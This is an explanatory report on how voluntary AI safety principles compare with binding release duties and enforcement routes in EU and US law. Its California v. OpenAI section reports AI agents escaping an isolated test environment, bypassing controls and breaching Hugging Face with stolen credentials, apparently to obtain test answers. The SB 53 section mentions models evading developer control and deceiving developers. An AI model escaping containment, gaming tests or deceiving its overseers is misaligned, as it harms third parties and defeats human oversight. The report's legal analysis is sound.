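# Objective standards for AI release decisions: from voluntary principles to binding duties

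## What AI principles promise, what the law requires, and what counts as a release

An organisation makes a release decision when it puts its AI system into use, whether with its own staff, selected customers or the public. Companies have mostly made these decisions under their own rules. Large developers publish principles about safety, security and privacy, and since 2023 many have also made written commitments to governments. Over the same period, legislators began to impose duties in these areas, and companies must meet some of those duties before release. The broadest of these laws is the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024 and amended in 2026. California and New York have narrower statutes for developers of the most capable models, known as frontier models.

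Principles and laws share much of their vocabulary. The practical difference lies in whether anyone can establish that a particular release falls short.

### Principles and requirements

The statement "we build safe systems" doesn't specify which kind of harm it covers or how much of that harm would be too much. If a company releases a chatbot that answers medical questions, and one answer in every thousand is dangerous, a critic will point to the dangerous answers. The company can reply that doctors also make mistakes, or that by "safe" it meant that the chatbot would not help anyone build a weapon. Both sides can be sincere, and they cannot settle the disagreement from the statement alone.

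Companies and governments still publish statements of this kind. On 4 December 2026 the Ditchley Foundation, a British nonprofit that hosts policy conferences, published the Dumfries House Principles on AI after talks with participants from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and others. Under the principles, as LaCasse reported in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, developers will build models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design". The principles include no test for these qualities. This is hardly a drafting error, since the drafters did not intend a regulatory system, according to the Ditchley Foundation's *Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI* (2026). But without a test, a signatory could release almost any model and nobody could show a breach.

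From here on, these terms have fixed meanings. A **provider** is the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A **principle** states a general aim without naming a test or a result that would count as failure. A **requirement** is specific enough that two competent assessors with the same evidence would agree on whether the provider meets it. An **acceptance criterion** is the condition, fixed before testing, under which the provider accepts a risk and may release the system or model. A **release gate** is a point in development that a system may not pass until a named person or body has reviewed specified evidence and given approval.

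For the medical chatbot, a requirement might be that the provider ask the final version a fixed set of questions and have outside physicians grade the answers. The acceptance criterion would state the maximum number of dangerous answers the provider will accept. At the release gate, the head of medical safety would read the results and either sign off on the release or refuse. People could still argue that the limit is too high, but the results would settle whether the chatbot met it.

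### Two senses of "objective"

Lawyers call a standard objective when a court judges conduct against an outside measure rather than what the person honestly believed. The classic English case is *Vaughan v Menlove* (1837), in which a man built a haystack that caught fire and burned his neighbour's cottages. He argued that he had acted to the best of his judgment, but the court held him to the caution of a person of ordinary prudence. By the same reasoning, a provider's sincere confidence in its model is no defence under an objective standard if a careful provider would have tested further.

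In measurement the word has another meaning: a result is objective if a second assessor, following the same procedure, gets the same answer.

A release standard needs both an outside measure and a reproducible result, and either can exist without the other. "Reasonable care" is an outside measure, but two experts may apply it to the same model and disagree. A company can publish a benchmark that any laboratory could rerun with identical results, yet have chosen both the benchmark and the passing score to suit a model it had already built. Even when a government supplies the outside measure, secrecy can prevent others from reproducing the result. In *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, CBS News reported in September 2026 that the US government had finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but had not released it, so outsiders could not repeat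 the tests.

### What counts as a release

A model usually reaches its users in steps, and legal duties attach to different ones.

**Internal use** comes first. The provider's own staff, or software agents they run, work with a model that outsiders cannot access. Some risks already exist at this stage, including theft of the model's weights, the numerical parameters that training produces. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, collected company policies on this point in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Under OpenAI's policy, a model with "High" capability needs safeguards against severe harm before deployment, while a model with "Critical" capability needs them during development, whether or not the company plans to release it. The AI Act also covers some internal use, because "putting into service" includes supply for the provider's own use. For example,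 a company that builds a recruitment tool and uses it only on its own applicants has put the tool into service.

**Limited access** means that the provider opens the model to chosen testers or customers. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, says that Anthropic did this in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. The test under the AI Act is whether the provider supplies the system on the EU market in the course of a commercial activity, for payment or free, regardless of how many people get access or whether the system is labeled a "beta". The Act generally doesn't cover research and testing before that point, except for testing in real-world conditions.

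Most people use "release" to mean **general availability**, when anyone can sign up, and most published principles seem to address this stage. Publishing **downloadable weights** goes further, because a provider can patch or withdraw a faulty model on its own servers but not the copies that other people hold. Those people can also retrain the model to remove its safeguards.

A **material update** can amount to a new release, because retraining a model or connecting it to new tools may change how it behaves. The AI Act requires a fresh conformity assessment (in which a provider shows, before sale, that a product meets the legal requirements) when someone substantially modifies a high-risk system. SB 53, California's frontier AI law, also covers substantially modified versions of a frontier model. Neither statute sets a numerical threshold for "substantially", so providers have to judge for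 themselves whether many routine updates qualify.

Some duties begin before any of these steps. EU data protection law applies from the moment a developer collects personal data for training. The AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training computation passes 10^25 floating-point operations. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will pass this threshold, so the duty can arise while the model is still in training.

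### How voluntary commitments grew

Google and Microsoft had published AI principles by 2018. Google promised in its principles to build and test its systems for safety. In May 2019 the member governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted principles under which AI systems should be robust, secure and safe throughout their life and should not pose "unreasonable" safety risks. The governments did not define "unreasonable".

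The commitments the White House obtained in 2023 were more concrete. Seven companies signed in July and eight more in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) lists eight commitments, among them testing models by simulated attack ("red-teaming"), protecting unreleased weights, labelling AI-generated content and researching societal risks, including risks to privacy. The July text covered only generative models more powerful than anything then on the market, and the September text only those more powerful than the signatory's own best model, so neither covered an ordinary product built on an existing model.

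At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, which set out how a provider assesses severe risks from its models and what it will do at each level of risk. Four more companies joined later. The signatories promised to set thresholds for intolerable risk and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. According to *From Turing to Tomorrow* (2025), a history of British AI regulation, the Seoul text drew on frameworks that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already had. Governments were therefore asking the rest of the industry to adopt a form that three of its members had designed. Eight of the twenty signatories had still published no framework by late 2025, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

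The latest American text is an accord on internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed with the White House on 29 September 2026. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that President Trump called it "morally binding" and that the White House announced no means of enforcement. In December the companies accepted deadlines. Each is to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. LaCasse calls these deadlines binding, but Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, calls the pledges voluntary and notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. Stan's description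 is more accurate, since nobody has named a penalty for missing a deadline.

### How far companies kept their word

Wang and colleagues did the most detailed check of the 2023 commitments. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each an excerpt from the White House text, and scored all 16 signatories on what they had disclosed by the end of 2024. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed it had done what the indicator described.

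The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple last with 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of the sixteen scored zero. (The paper gives both 17% and 22.9% as the average for this commitment, but only 17% fits the individual scores it reports.) They did best on labelling AI-generated content, but the 92% average overstates their performance because half the companies made no audio or image models and so passed by default. The other eight averaged 84%.

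The scores in this study measure what companies disclose, which is only indirect evidence of what they do. A zero means that the researchers found no public evidence that a company kept a commitment, but the company may still have kept it. Companies have fair reasons not to disclose how they protect their model weights, and they never agreed to publish proof except under the commitment on public reporting.

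Loosely worded commitments are also hard to score reproducibly. Two of the authors independently judged all 480 pairings of company and indicator and agreed on 363 (75.6%). That is weaker than it sounds, because two people guessing at random would agree about half the time on yes-or-no questions where companies earn about half the points. The authors attributed much of the disagreement to the wording. For example, they could find no firm meaning for "advances privacy" in one indicator. They gave Meta the point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, but noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse material.

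Later studies have mostly examined the frameworks that followed from Seoul. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic's framework scored highest at 34%, Cohere's lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that low scores may be natural in such a young field. The criteria were also far more demanding than the Seoul text, so a company could keep its Seoul promise in full and still score badly.

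The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on extreme risks from AI, has outside experts grade companies on a wider range of conduct. In the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), none of the nine companies earned better than a C+ overall, and grades for safety frameworks alone ran from B- to F. These grades do not certify that any model is safe, as eWeek cautioned in *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). The reviewers also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development at specified danger thresholds, as Axios reported in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). This finding matters more for release decisions than the grades do, because a provider that can move its threshold as a model approaches it has no acceptance criterion, however precise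 the original number was.

### Duties that apply before release

The table lists the main general EU and US laws that require a company to have something in place before it releases an AI product or, for privacy, before it starts using personal data. Laws for particular sectors, such as medical devices, also apply.

The 2026 amendments set new start dates for the duties on high-risk AI systems. Duties for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and education start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than first planned, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). Duties for AI inside regulated products start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

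| Law | Subject | Who must comply | From | What must exist before release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Safety | Providers of any AI system | 2 February 2025; two further bans from 2 December 2026 | Nothing suffices: the provider may not release the system |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models with systemic risk | Safety, security | Providers of the most capable models | 2 August 2025 | Model evaluations, risk mitigation and adequate cybersecurity, which a provider can show through the EU Code of Practice |
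| EU AI Act: stand-alone high-risk systems | Safety, security | Providers | 2 December 2027 | A conformity assessment |
| EU AI Act: high-risk AI in regulated products | Safety, security | Providers | 2 August 2028 | A conformity assessment |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Security | Manufacturers of connected hardware and software | 11 December 2027 | A cybersecurity risk assessment and a conformity assessment |
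| EU General Data Protection Regulation | Privacy | Organisations that decide why and how to use personal data | 25 May 2018 | A lawful basis and, where the risk to people is high, an impact assessment |
| California SB 53 | Safety, security | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2026 | A published safety framework and a report on the model |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety, security | Large frontier developers | 1 January 2027 | A published safety framework |
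| California privacy regulations | Privacy | Larger businesses whose use of personal data poses significant risk | 1 January 2026, for new uses | A risk assessment |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act | All three | Most companies | 1938, for deceptive practices | Evidence for the claims the company makes |

The American rows are mostly state law. No federal statute sets a general safety test that an AI system must pass before release, and the June 2026 executive order on government access to frontier models before release created only a voluntary scheme. In the EU, some requirements do not apply yet. A company that screens its own job applicants with a tool it built usually needs a data protection impact assessment today, but it will not need a conformity assessment under the AI Act until December 2027.

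## How a voluntary promise becomes legally enforceable

A company that breaks a voluntary safety promise faces no set penalty, but it can still lose in court. Older laws on advertising, personal injury, product liability and securities can make companies liable for what they tell people and for acting carelessly. For example, a regulator may treat a broken safety pledge as false advertising, and an injured user may cite the pledge as evidence that the company knew what precautions it should take.

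| Route | Who can sue | What they must prove |
|---|---|---|
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, Section 5 (deception) | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) only | A claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers on a point that matters to their choices |
| California Unfair Competition Law | The attorney general and some local prosecutors; private parties who lost money or property | An unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practice |
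| EU Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, Article 6(2)(b) | National authorities, consumer groups and others, depending on the country | Breach of a firm, verifiable commitment in a code that the company told consumers it was bound by, with a likely effect on their decisions |
| Negligence | People to whom the company owed a duty of care | Failure to take reasonable care, which caused them harm |
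| EU Product Liability Directive | Individuals who suffered injury, or loss of private property or data | A defect, the damage and a causal link, but no fault |
| Contract | Usually only the other party | Breach of a term and, for damages, a loss |
| US securities fraud (Rule 10b-5) | Investors and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | A materially false or misleading statement, made knowingly or recklessly; investors must also prove reliance and loss |
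| Directors' duty of oversight (Delaware) | Shareholders, on the company's behalf | Directors in bad faith set up no system to monitor a central risk, or ignored its warnings |

### Deception

The FTC does not have to show that a company meant to mislead anyone or that consumers lost money. It also expects a company to have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before making it. If a provider advertises that its chatbot refuses 99% of requests for self-harm instructions but has never measured the rate, the advertisement is deceptive even if a later measurement confirms the figure.

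Large penalties usually come only after a second offence. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the FTC's main power to seek injunctions does not let it recover money. A first case therefore tends to end in an order to stop, and fines follow if the company breaks the order. Facebook accepted such an order over broken privacy promises in 2012 and agreed in 2019 to pay $5 billion for violating it. State prosecutors can often seek penalties for a first violation.

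Courts treat vague praise as "puffery" rather than a factual claim, and assume that reasonable buyers discount it. In *Southland Sod Farms v. Stover Seed* (1997), a case about grass seed advertisements, a federal appeals court held that the slogan "Less is More" was puffery, but that a competitor could sue over "50% Less Mowing" because the reduction could be measured.

OpenAI's statements cited in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), a lawsuit over the marketing of ChatGPT, vary in how easily they can be tested. Nobody could test the claim that safety is "core to our mission". The claim that ChatGPT's agent surpasses human performance on realistic data science tasks names a task and a comparison, so a regulator could ask for the results behind it. Assurances to parents that ChatGPT is safe for teenagers are harder to classify. "Safe" is vague, but a parent could reasonably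 take it to mean that the chatbot won't discuss methods of suicide with a child.

In the EU, Article 6(2)(b) applies a similar test to codes of conduct. A company misleads consumers if it breaks a commitment that is firm and "capable of being verified", it has told them that it is bound by the code, and the practice is likely to change an average consumer's decision. The Dumfries House pledge of safe and honest models would probably fail the first condition. The companies' Seoul promise to publish a safety framework would pass it, since anyone can check whether the framework exists. A consumer group would still have to show that the company advertised its Seoul commitment and that this mattered to buyers, and few people choose a chatbot for that reason.

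A company's own principles probably don't count as a code, because the directive's definition seems to assume rules that several traders can sign up to. False factual claims in those principles can still breach the directive's general ban on misleading consumers. Business customers cannot rely on either rule, since the directive covers only sales to consumers.

Under both systems, a provider can usually withdraw a promise about future models by publishing a new policy before it acts. For example, a company that openly lowers a safety threshold in March and releases a model under the new threshold in April has probably not deceived anyone.

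### Negligence

Under negligence law, a company must take reasonable care, and a court decides what that means. Most American courts let a jury see the company's internal policy as evidence, but they do not treat a breach of the policy as negligence in itself. Otherwise a company with strict rules would face a higher legal standard than a competitor with lax ones.

The policy can still seriously weaken a provider's defense in court. Suppose the policy requires two weeks of testing for conversations about self-harm, but the provider releases a chatbot after three days. If a user is then hurt, the policy is evidence that the provider's own experts thought the longer test necessary and that the provider could have run it. The provider may answer that its policy went beyond what reasonable care required. It may also argue that the missing days made no difference, and the injured user has to prove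 that they did.

Industry practice is also only evidence of reasonable care. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a storm that a radio forecast would have warned their crews about. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court still found the owner liable because a whole industry may be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. AI companies therefore can't rule out liability by showing that their competitors test as little as they do.

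A promise has more force when a company takes on a protective task that it had no duty to perform. The standard example is *Indian Towing Co. v. United States* (1955). The Coast Guard had no obligation to run a lighthouse, but the Supreme Court held that once it did, and sailors relied on the light, it had to take care to keep the light working. Under the rule that most states follow, someone who undertakes a service that protects others is liable for physical harm if they perform it carelessly and one of three conditions holds: their carelessness increased the risk, they had taken over another party's duty to the victim, or someone relied on them.

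Plaintiffs have begun to apply this rule to chatbots. In Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026), a California man who says ChatGPT nearly led to his death pleads negligent undertaking, ordinary negligence and strict product liability. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, another California plaintiff says OpenAI once deactivated her stalker's account after flagging him for "Mass Casualty Weapons" activity but failed to warn the people named in his chats.

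These claims are hard to win because a victim who had never heard of OpenAI's monitoring didn't rely on it, and imperfect monitoring may leave people no worse off than they would be with no monitoring. OpenAI also disputes the duty itself, arguing in a case over the 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

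### Product liability

Product liability removes the need to prove carelessness in some cases, but American courts have not settled whether a chatbot is a product. Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* summarises OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not one, made in a request to dismiss three suits over the same shooting. But in May 2025 a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims against the companion app Character.AI to proceed where they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. That early ruling only decided whether the case could continue, and it doesn't bind other courts.

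The EU's new Product Liability Directive defines software, including AI, as a product. It applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that a person is entitled to expect or that the law requires.

An injured person normally has to prove the defect, but a court must presume one in three situations:

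- The company fails to disclose relevant evidence that the court has ordered it to produce.
- The product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred.
- The damage came from an obvious malfunction during normal or foreseeable use.

A court must also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

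The second presumption applies only to mandatory requirements, so a voluntary promise does not trigger it. A promise can still matter because courts consider how a company presents a product when they decide how much safety people may expect. A provider that markets a chatbot as suitable for medical questions raises the standard for its own product. The AI Act's duties for high-risk systems start only in December 2027, so claimants in early cases will have fewer mandatory AI requirements to cite, and presentation may matter more.

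### Contracts, investors and directors

A promise is easiest to enforce when it is a term of a contract. Consumer terms of service rarely help, because they usually offer the product "as is". A hospital or bank with bargaining power can require its supplier to complete a named test before each update, and can claim damages or end the contract if the supplier skips it.

Governments can also bargain for binding commitments. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, cleared OpenAI's corporate restructuring in 2025 after signing a binding agreement with the company. The agreement required an internal committee to review each model's safety and security, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which summarises POLITICO's reporting. The White House pledges involved no comparable exchange, so a court would be unlikely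 to treat them as contracts.

Investors can sue over safety claims that affect the price of their shares, and here too courts separate facts from puffery. After hackers breached the software company SolarWinds, the SEC sued it for fraud. In 2024 a federal judge let the SEC pursue its claim over a website statement about the company's password and access controls, but dismissed claims over press releases and blog posts that praised its security in general terms. The SEC dropped the case in November 2025, so no court decided whether the website statement was fraudulent.

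A company that sells shares to the public for the first time faces stricter rules, because buyers can sue it over a material falsehood in its registration statement without proving intent. Anthropic filed an amended registration statement in November 2026, so it may soon face this liability for how it describes its safety practices.

Shareholders can also sue directors, though they seldom win. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), Delaware's highest court allowed a claim against the board of an ice cream maker after contaminated products killed three people. The board had no committee or regular process for food safety, the company's most important risk. An AI company's directors would be in a similar position if they approved a safety framework and then never asked for the results it requires. Breaking a voluntary policy would not be enough to make them liable without evidence of bad faith.

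### California v. OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 Bonta sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court over a cyberattack that the company's AI agents had carried out in July. OpenAI had been testing the hacking abilities of experimental models in an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. The agents escaped and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and datasets. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown vulnerability, according to OpenAI's public statement of 21 July and Boone (2026), *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*.

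OpenAI acknowledged in its 26 August report that the models had bypassed the controls and compromised parts of its own research infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face concluded that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. The agents accessed five customer datasets.

The rest of the state's account consists of allegations. Bonta claims that about 700 agents took part over roughly two and a half days. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately removed safeguards from experimental models and ignored or missed signs of escape in the preceding weeks. Bonta says that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, and that it had publicly disclosed only 27 such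 incidents.

Bonta also alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The state says OpenAI publicly described robust monitoring and secure test environments, and a breach of the internal policies would be evidence that those descriptions were false. The policies alone couldn't deceive consumers who never saw them. OpenAI would struggle to dismiss a claim of isolation as puffery, because whether a test environment can reach the internet is a question of fact. It could more easily argue that a word like "robust" is puffery.

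The suit makes two claims, under the Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance. The state can win the first just by showing that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead the public. The second requires a substantial and unreasonable interference with a right that the whole community shares. In 2017 a California appeals court relied on nuisance law to uphold an order making three manufacturers pay to remove lead paint from older homes, because they had promoted it for indoor use while knowing that it was toxic. Other states read the doctrine more narrowly, and Oklahoma's highest court refused in 2021 to apply it to the marketing of opioids. Applying it to software tests inside a company would stretch it further, though the harm at Hugging Face occurred outside the company.

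Bonta wants the court to order an end to the alleged practices, make the two defendants surrender any profits from them, and impose a penalty of $2,500 on each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $400,000, a trivial sum for OpenAI. Counting each misleading statement as a violation could produce a far larger total. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson by counting individual communications about its pelvic mesh implants. An order to end the practices would probably matter more than the money, since it could turn OpenAI's voluntary controls into obligations that a judge supervises.

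OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. He said the company had published technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards since July. His point about other labs is a reasonable answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but a poor one to the charge of deception, which depends on what OpenAI told the public about its own tests.

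### Florida, the FTC and the nonprofits

Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. Its case concerns a product already on general release. The state alleges that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT as safe and reliable while it encouraged vulnerable people toward suicide, helped mass shooters and collected children's data. The suit has ten counts, including deceptive practices, negligence, strict liability and public nuisance, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Because Florida pleaded several legal theories, it could still win on defective design if the court treated OpenAI's safety claims as puffery.

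This case produced the only reported ruling in the actions described here, a procedural one that did not decide whether OpenAI deceived anyone. In September a federal judge sent the suit back to state court (Dickerson, 2026, *Judge sends Fla. OpenAI, Altman suit back to state court*). Florida had disclaimed any federal claim in its complaint.

Two weeks later, Florida asked the state court for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from misrepresenting ChatGPT's safety and from developing new models without independent safeguards (Stan, 2026, *Stop calling it safe*). The first restriction follows from deception law. The second would impose a condition on development that no Florida statute contains, and the state supports it partly by noting that OpenAI's leaders have publicly called for restraint.

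The FTC is at an earlier stage. CBS News reported in October 2026 that the agency had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations, and Axios reported later that month that it had demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. The FTC could use these to compare the companies' public claims with their internal records, but issuing a subpoena does not mean it has accused anyone of breaking the law.

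Four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, filed the broadest suit on 12 November 2026. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reported that they asked a San Francisco court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division from developing or deploying new models. Like Bonta, they rely on the Unfair Competition Law. But Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens mainly with the companies' own warnings and contains little about broken promises. It quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on a roughly 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning, in its registration statement, that the entire insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

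This suit faces obstacles that Bonta's does not. As private parties, the nonprofits must show that they lost money or property. California's Supreme Court made this easier in 2023 by holding that an organisation can qualify if it diverts staff time to counter the practice it complains of. The nonprofits must also show that the companies' conduct is unlawful or unfair. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) reports that the practices they call unlawful include recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their successors. No California statute bans that by name, and a company's admission that its work is dangerous doesn't make the work illegal.

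### Safe harbours

Some legislatures offer companies protection, called a safe harbour, if they follow a recognised framework. Its value depends on which claims it blocks and what a company must do to qualify.

The Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a short list of practices, such as developing an AI system with the intent to encourage self-harm. A company escapes liability if it discovers its own violation through an internal review and substantially complies with the generative AI profile from the US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) or another recognised framework. It can also escape liability without following a framework if it finds the violation through testing or outside feedback. Following a framework is therefore not enough on its own, although lawyers often describe the Act as protecting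 companies that follow NIST's AI risk framework.

The Texas provision applies only to violations of that act, which only the state's attorney general can enforce. It gives a company no defence against an injured user who sues for negligence, or against the FTC. NIST's framework also lists suggested actions without setting pass marks, so a company and the attorney general could easily disagree about what counts as "substantial" compliance.

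Colorado's AI law of 2024 contained a similar defence for companies that found and fixed a violation and followed NIST's framework or an equivalent. The state repealed it in May 2026, weeks before the law was due to take effect, so no court applied the defence. Companies that adopted the framework to qualify can still offer their work as evidence of reasonable care.

Ohio has offered broader protection for cybersecurity since 2018. A company that reasonably follows a recognised security framework has a defence when people sue it in tort over a data breach. This gives companies a stronger reason to adopt a framework, but victims bear more of the losses if the framework is weak. The EU's presumption of conformity, which treats products that meet recognised standards as complying with the law, is easier to justify because an authority can rebut it with evidence that a product breaks the law.

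### Whether enforcement punishes those who make promises

If courts enforce voluntary promises, companies may make fewer of them. Prosecutors can quote a provider's detailed testing policy against it, a risk that a competitor avoids by publishing nothing. The nonprofits' suit supports this worry because it uses the companies' most candid warnings against them. The AI Safety Index reviewers found that companies have weakened or dropped several pause commitments. But competition could explain that as well as fear of lawsuits, and nobody has separated the two.

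A company that makes no promises can still be liable, because claims for negligence, product defects and public nuisance don't depend on a promise. A company with no testing policy can still cause harm by testing too little, and it will have no records to show a jury that it took care. Under the new EU directive, a company that cannot produce the evidence a court orders may face a presumption that its product was defective. Companies that improve also get some legal protection. In American negligence cases, plaintiffs generally can't use safety measures adopted after an accident to prove that the company was at fault for it.

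The reply is much weaker for deception and securities fraud. In *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024), the Supreme Court held that investors cannot sue under the main provision of Rule 10b-5 over pure silence, only over omissions that make a company's other statements misleading. The FTC likewise has little basis for a deception case against a company that makes no safety claims.

Few companies that sell to the public will stay silent about safety, but it is safer for them to be vague. "We take safety seriously" reassures customers and is almost certainly puffery, while "we test every model for 14 days" exposes the company to a lawsuit if it tests any model for less time. Deception law therefore discourages the precise statements that outsiders would need to check a release decision.

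Legislators can reduce this incentive by making publication compulsory. California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish frameworks and follow them. A watchdog group, the Midas Project, has already accused OpenAI of breaking its framework when it launched a coding model, according to Fortune (2026).

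## Laws that hold developers to their own safety frameworks

Under California's SB 53, developers write their own safety rules, and the state's Attorney General can seek a fine if a developer breaks them. The law sets no limit on how dangerous a model may be. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and New York and Illinois have since enacted similar laws.

### How SB 53 works

The law applies to developers of frontier models, meaning general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That is ten times the level at which the EU AI Act presumes systemic risk. Most duties fall on "large" frontier developers, whose revenue, including that of affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year. The law normally does not cover a company that builds a product on someone else's model.

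The law also covers only a few extreme risks. The act, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user. A chatbot that gives a patient dangerous medical advice doesn't pose a catastrophic risk under this definition.

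**The framework.** A large developer must publish a framework on ten topics, which Public.Law's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* lists. They include:

- how the developer sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and what safeguards it applies
- how it reviews both before it deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house
- how it uses outside assessors
- how it protects unreleased model weights
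- how it manages the risk that a model used internally will get around human oversight

The developer only has to describe how it "approaches" each topic. A company could cover the topic of outside assessors by writing that it consults outside experts when it thinks this useful, which would not commit it to any assessment.

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, but no official has to approve the release. Every report must give basic facts such as the model's intended uses. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the role of outside evaluators and any other steps they took under the framework. A system card, the technical report that usually accompanies a new model, can contain all this. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details, but they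 must keep the full text for five years.

Developers send a confidential summary of their assessments of internal use to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. They don't have to publish the assessments.

A developer must review its framework at least once a year. It may weaken the framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days of a material change. The act has no rule on whether a change takes effect before publication. A developer could therefore rewrite a clause, release a model the next day, publish the new clause three weeks later, and argue that it had followed the framework in force at the time of release.

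**Incidents.** Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must alert a suitable authority within 24 hours. The term covers harm from a catastrophic risk, death or injury resulting from stolen weights or loss of control of a model, and a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls. Deception counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

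These definitions are narrow. California said the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents fell below the reporting threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

**Misleading statements.** Frontier developers may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers may not make them about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable under the circumstances are exempt. The exemption does not cover the duty to follow the framework, so a developer that honestly misreads its own rules can still be liable for breaking them.

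**Penalties.** *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, as reproduced by Public.Law, makes a large developer liable for a penalty if it "fails to comply with its own frontier AI framework", fails to publish a required document, fails to report an incident or makes a banned statement. The penalty depends on severity and cannot exceed $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for it. An earlier version of the bill allowed $10 million, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025).

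The section applies only to large developers, so a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no fine under it. The Attorney General might still sue that developer under the Unfair Competition Law. Published frameworks may also fall under California's False Advertising Law, as Kumayama, Levi and colleagues note in *Landmark California AI Safety Legislation May Serve as a Model*.

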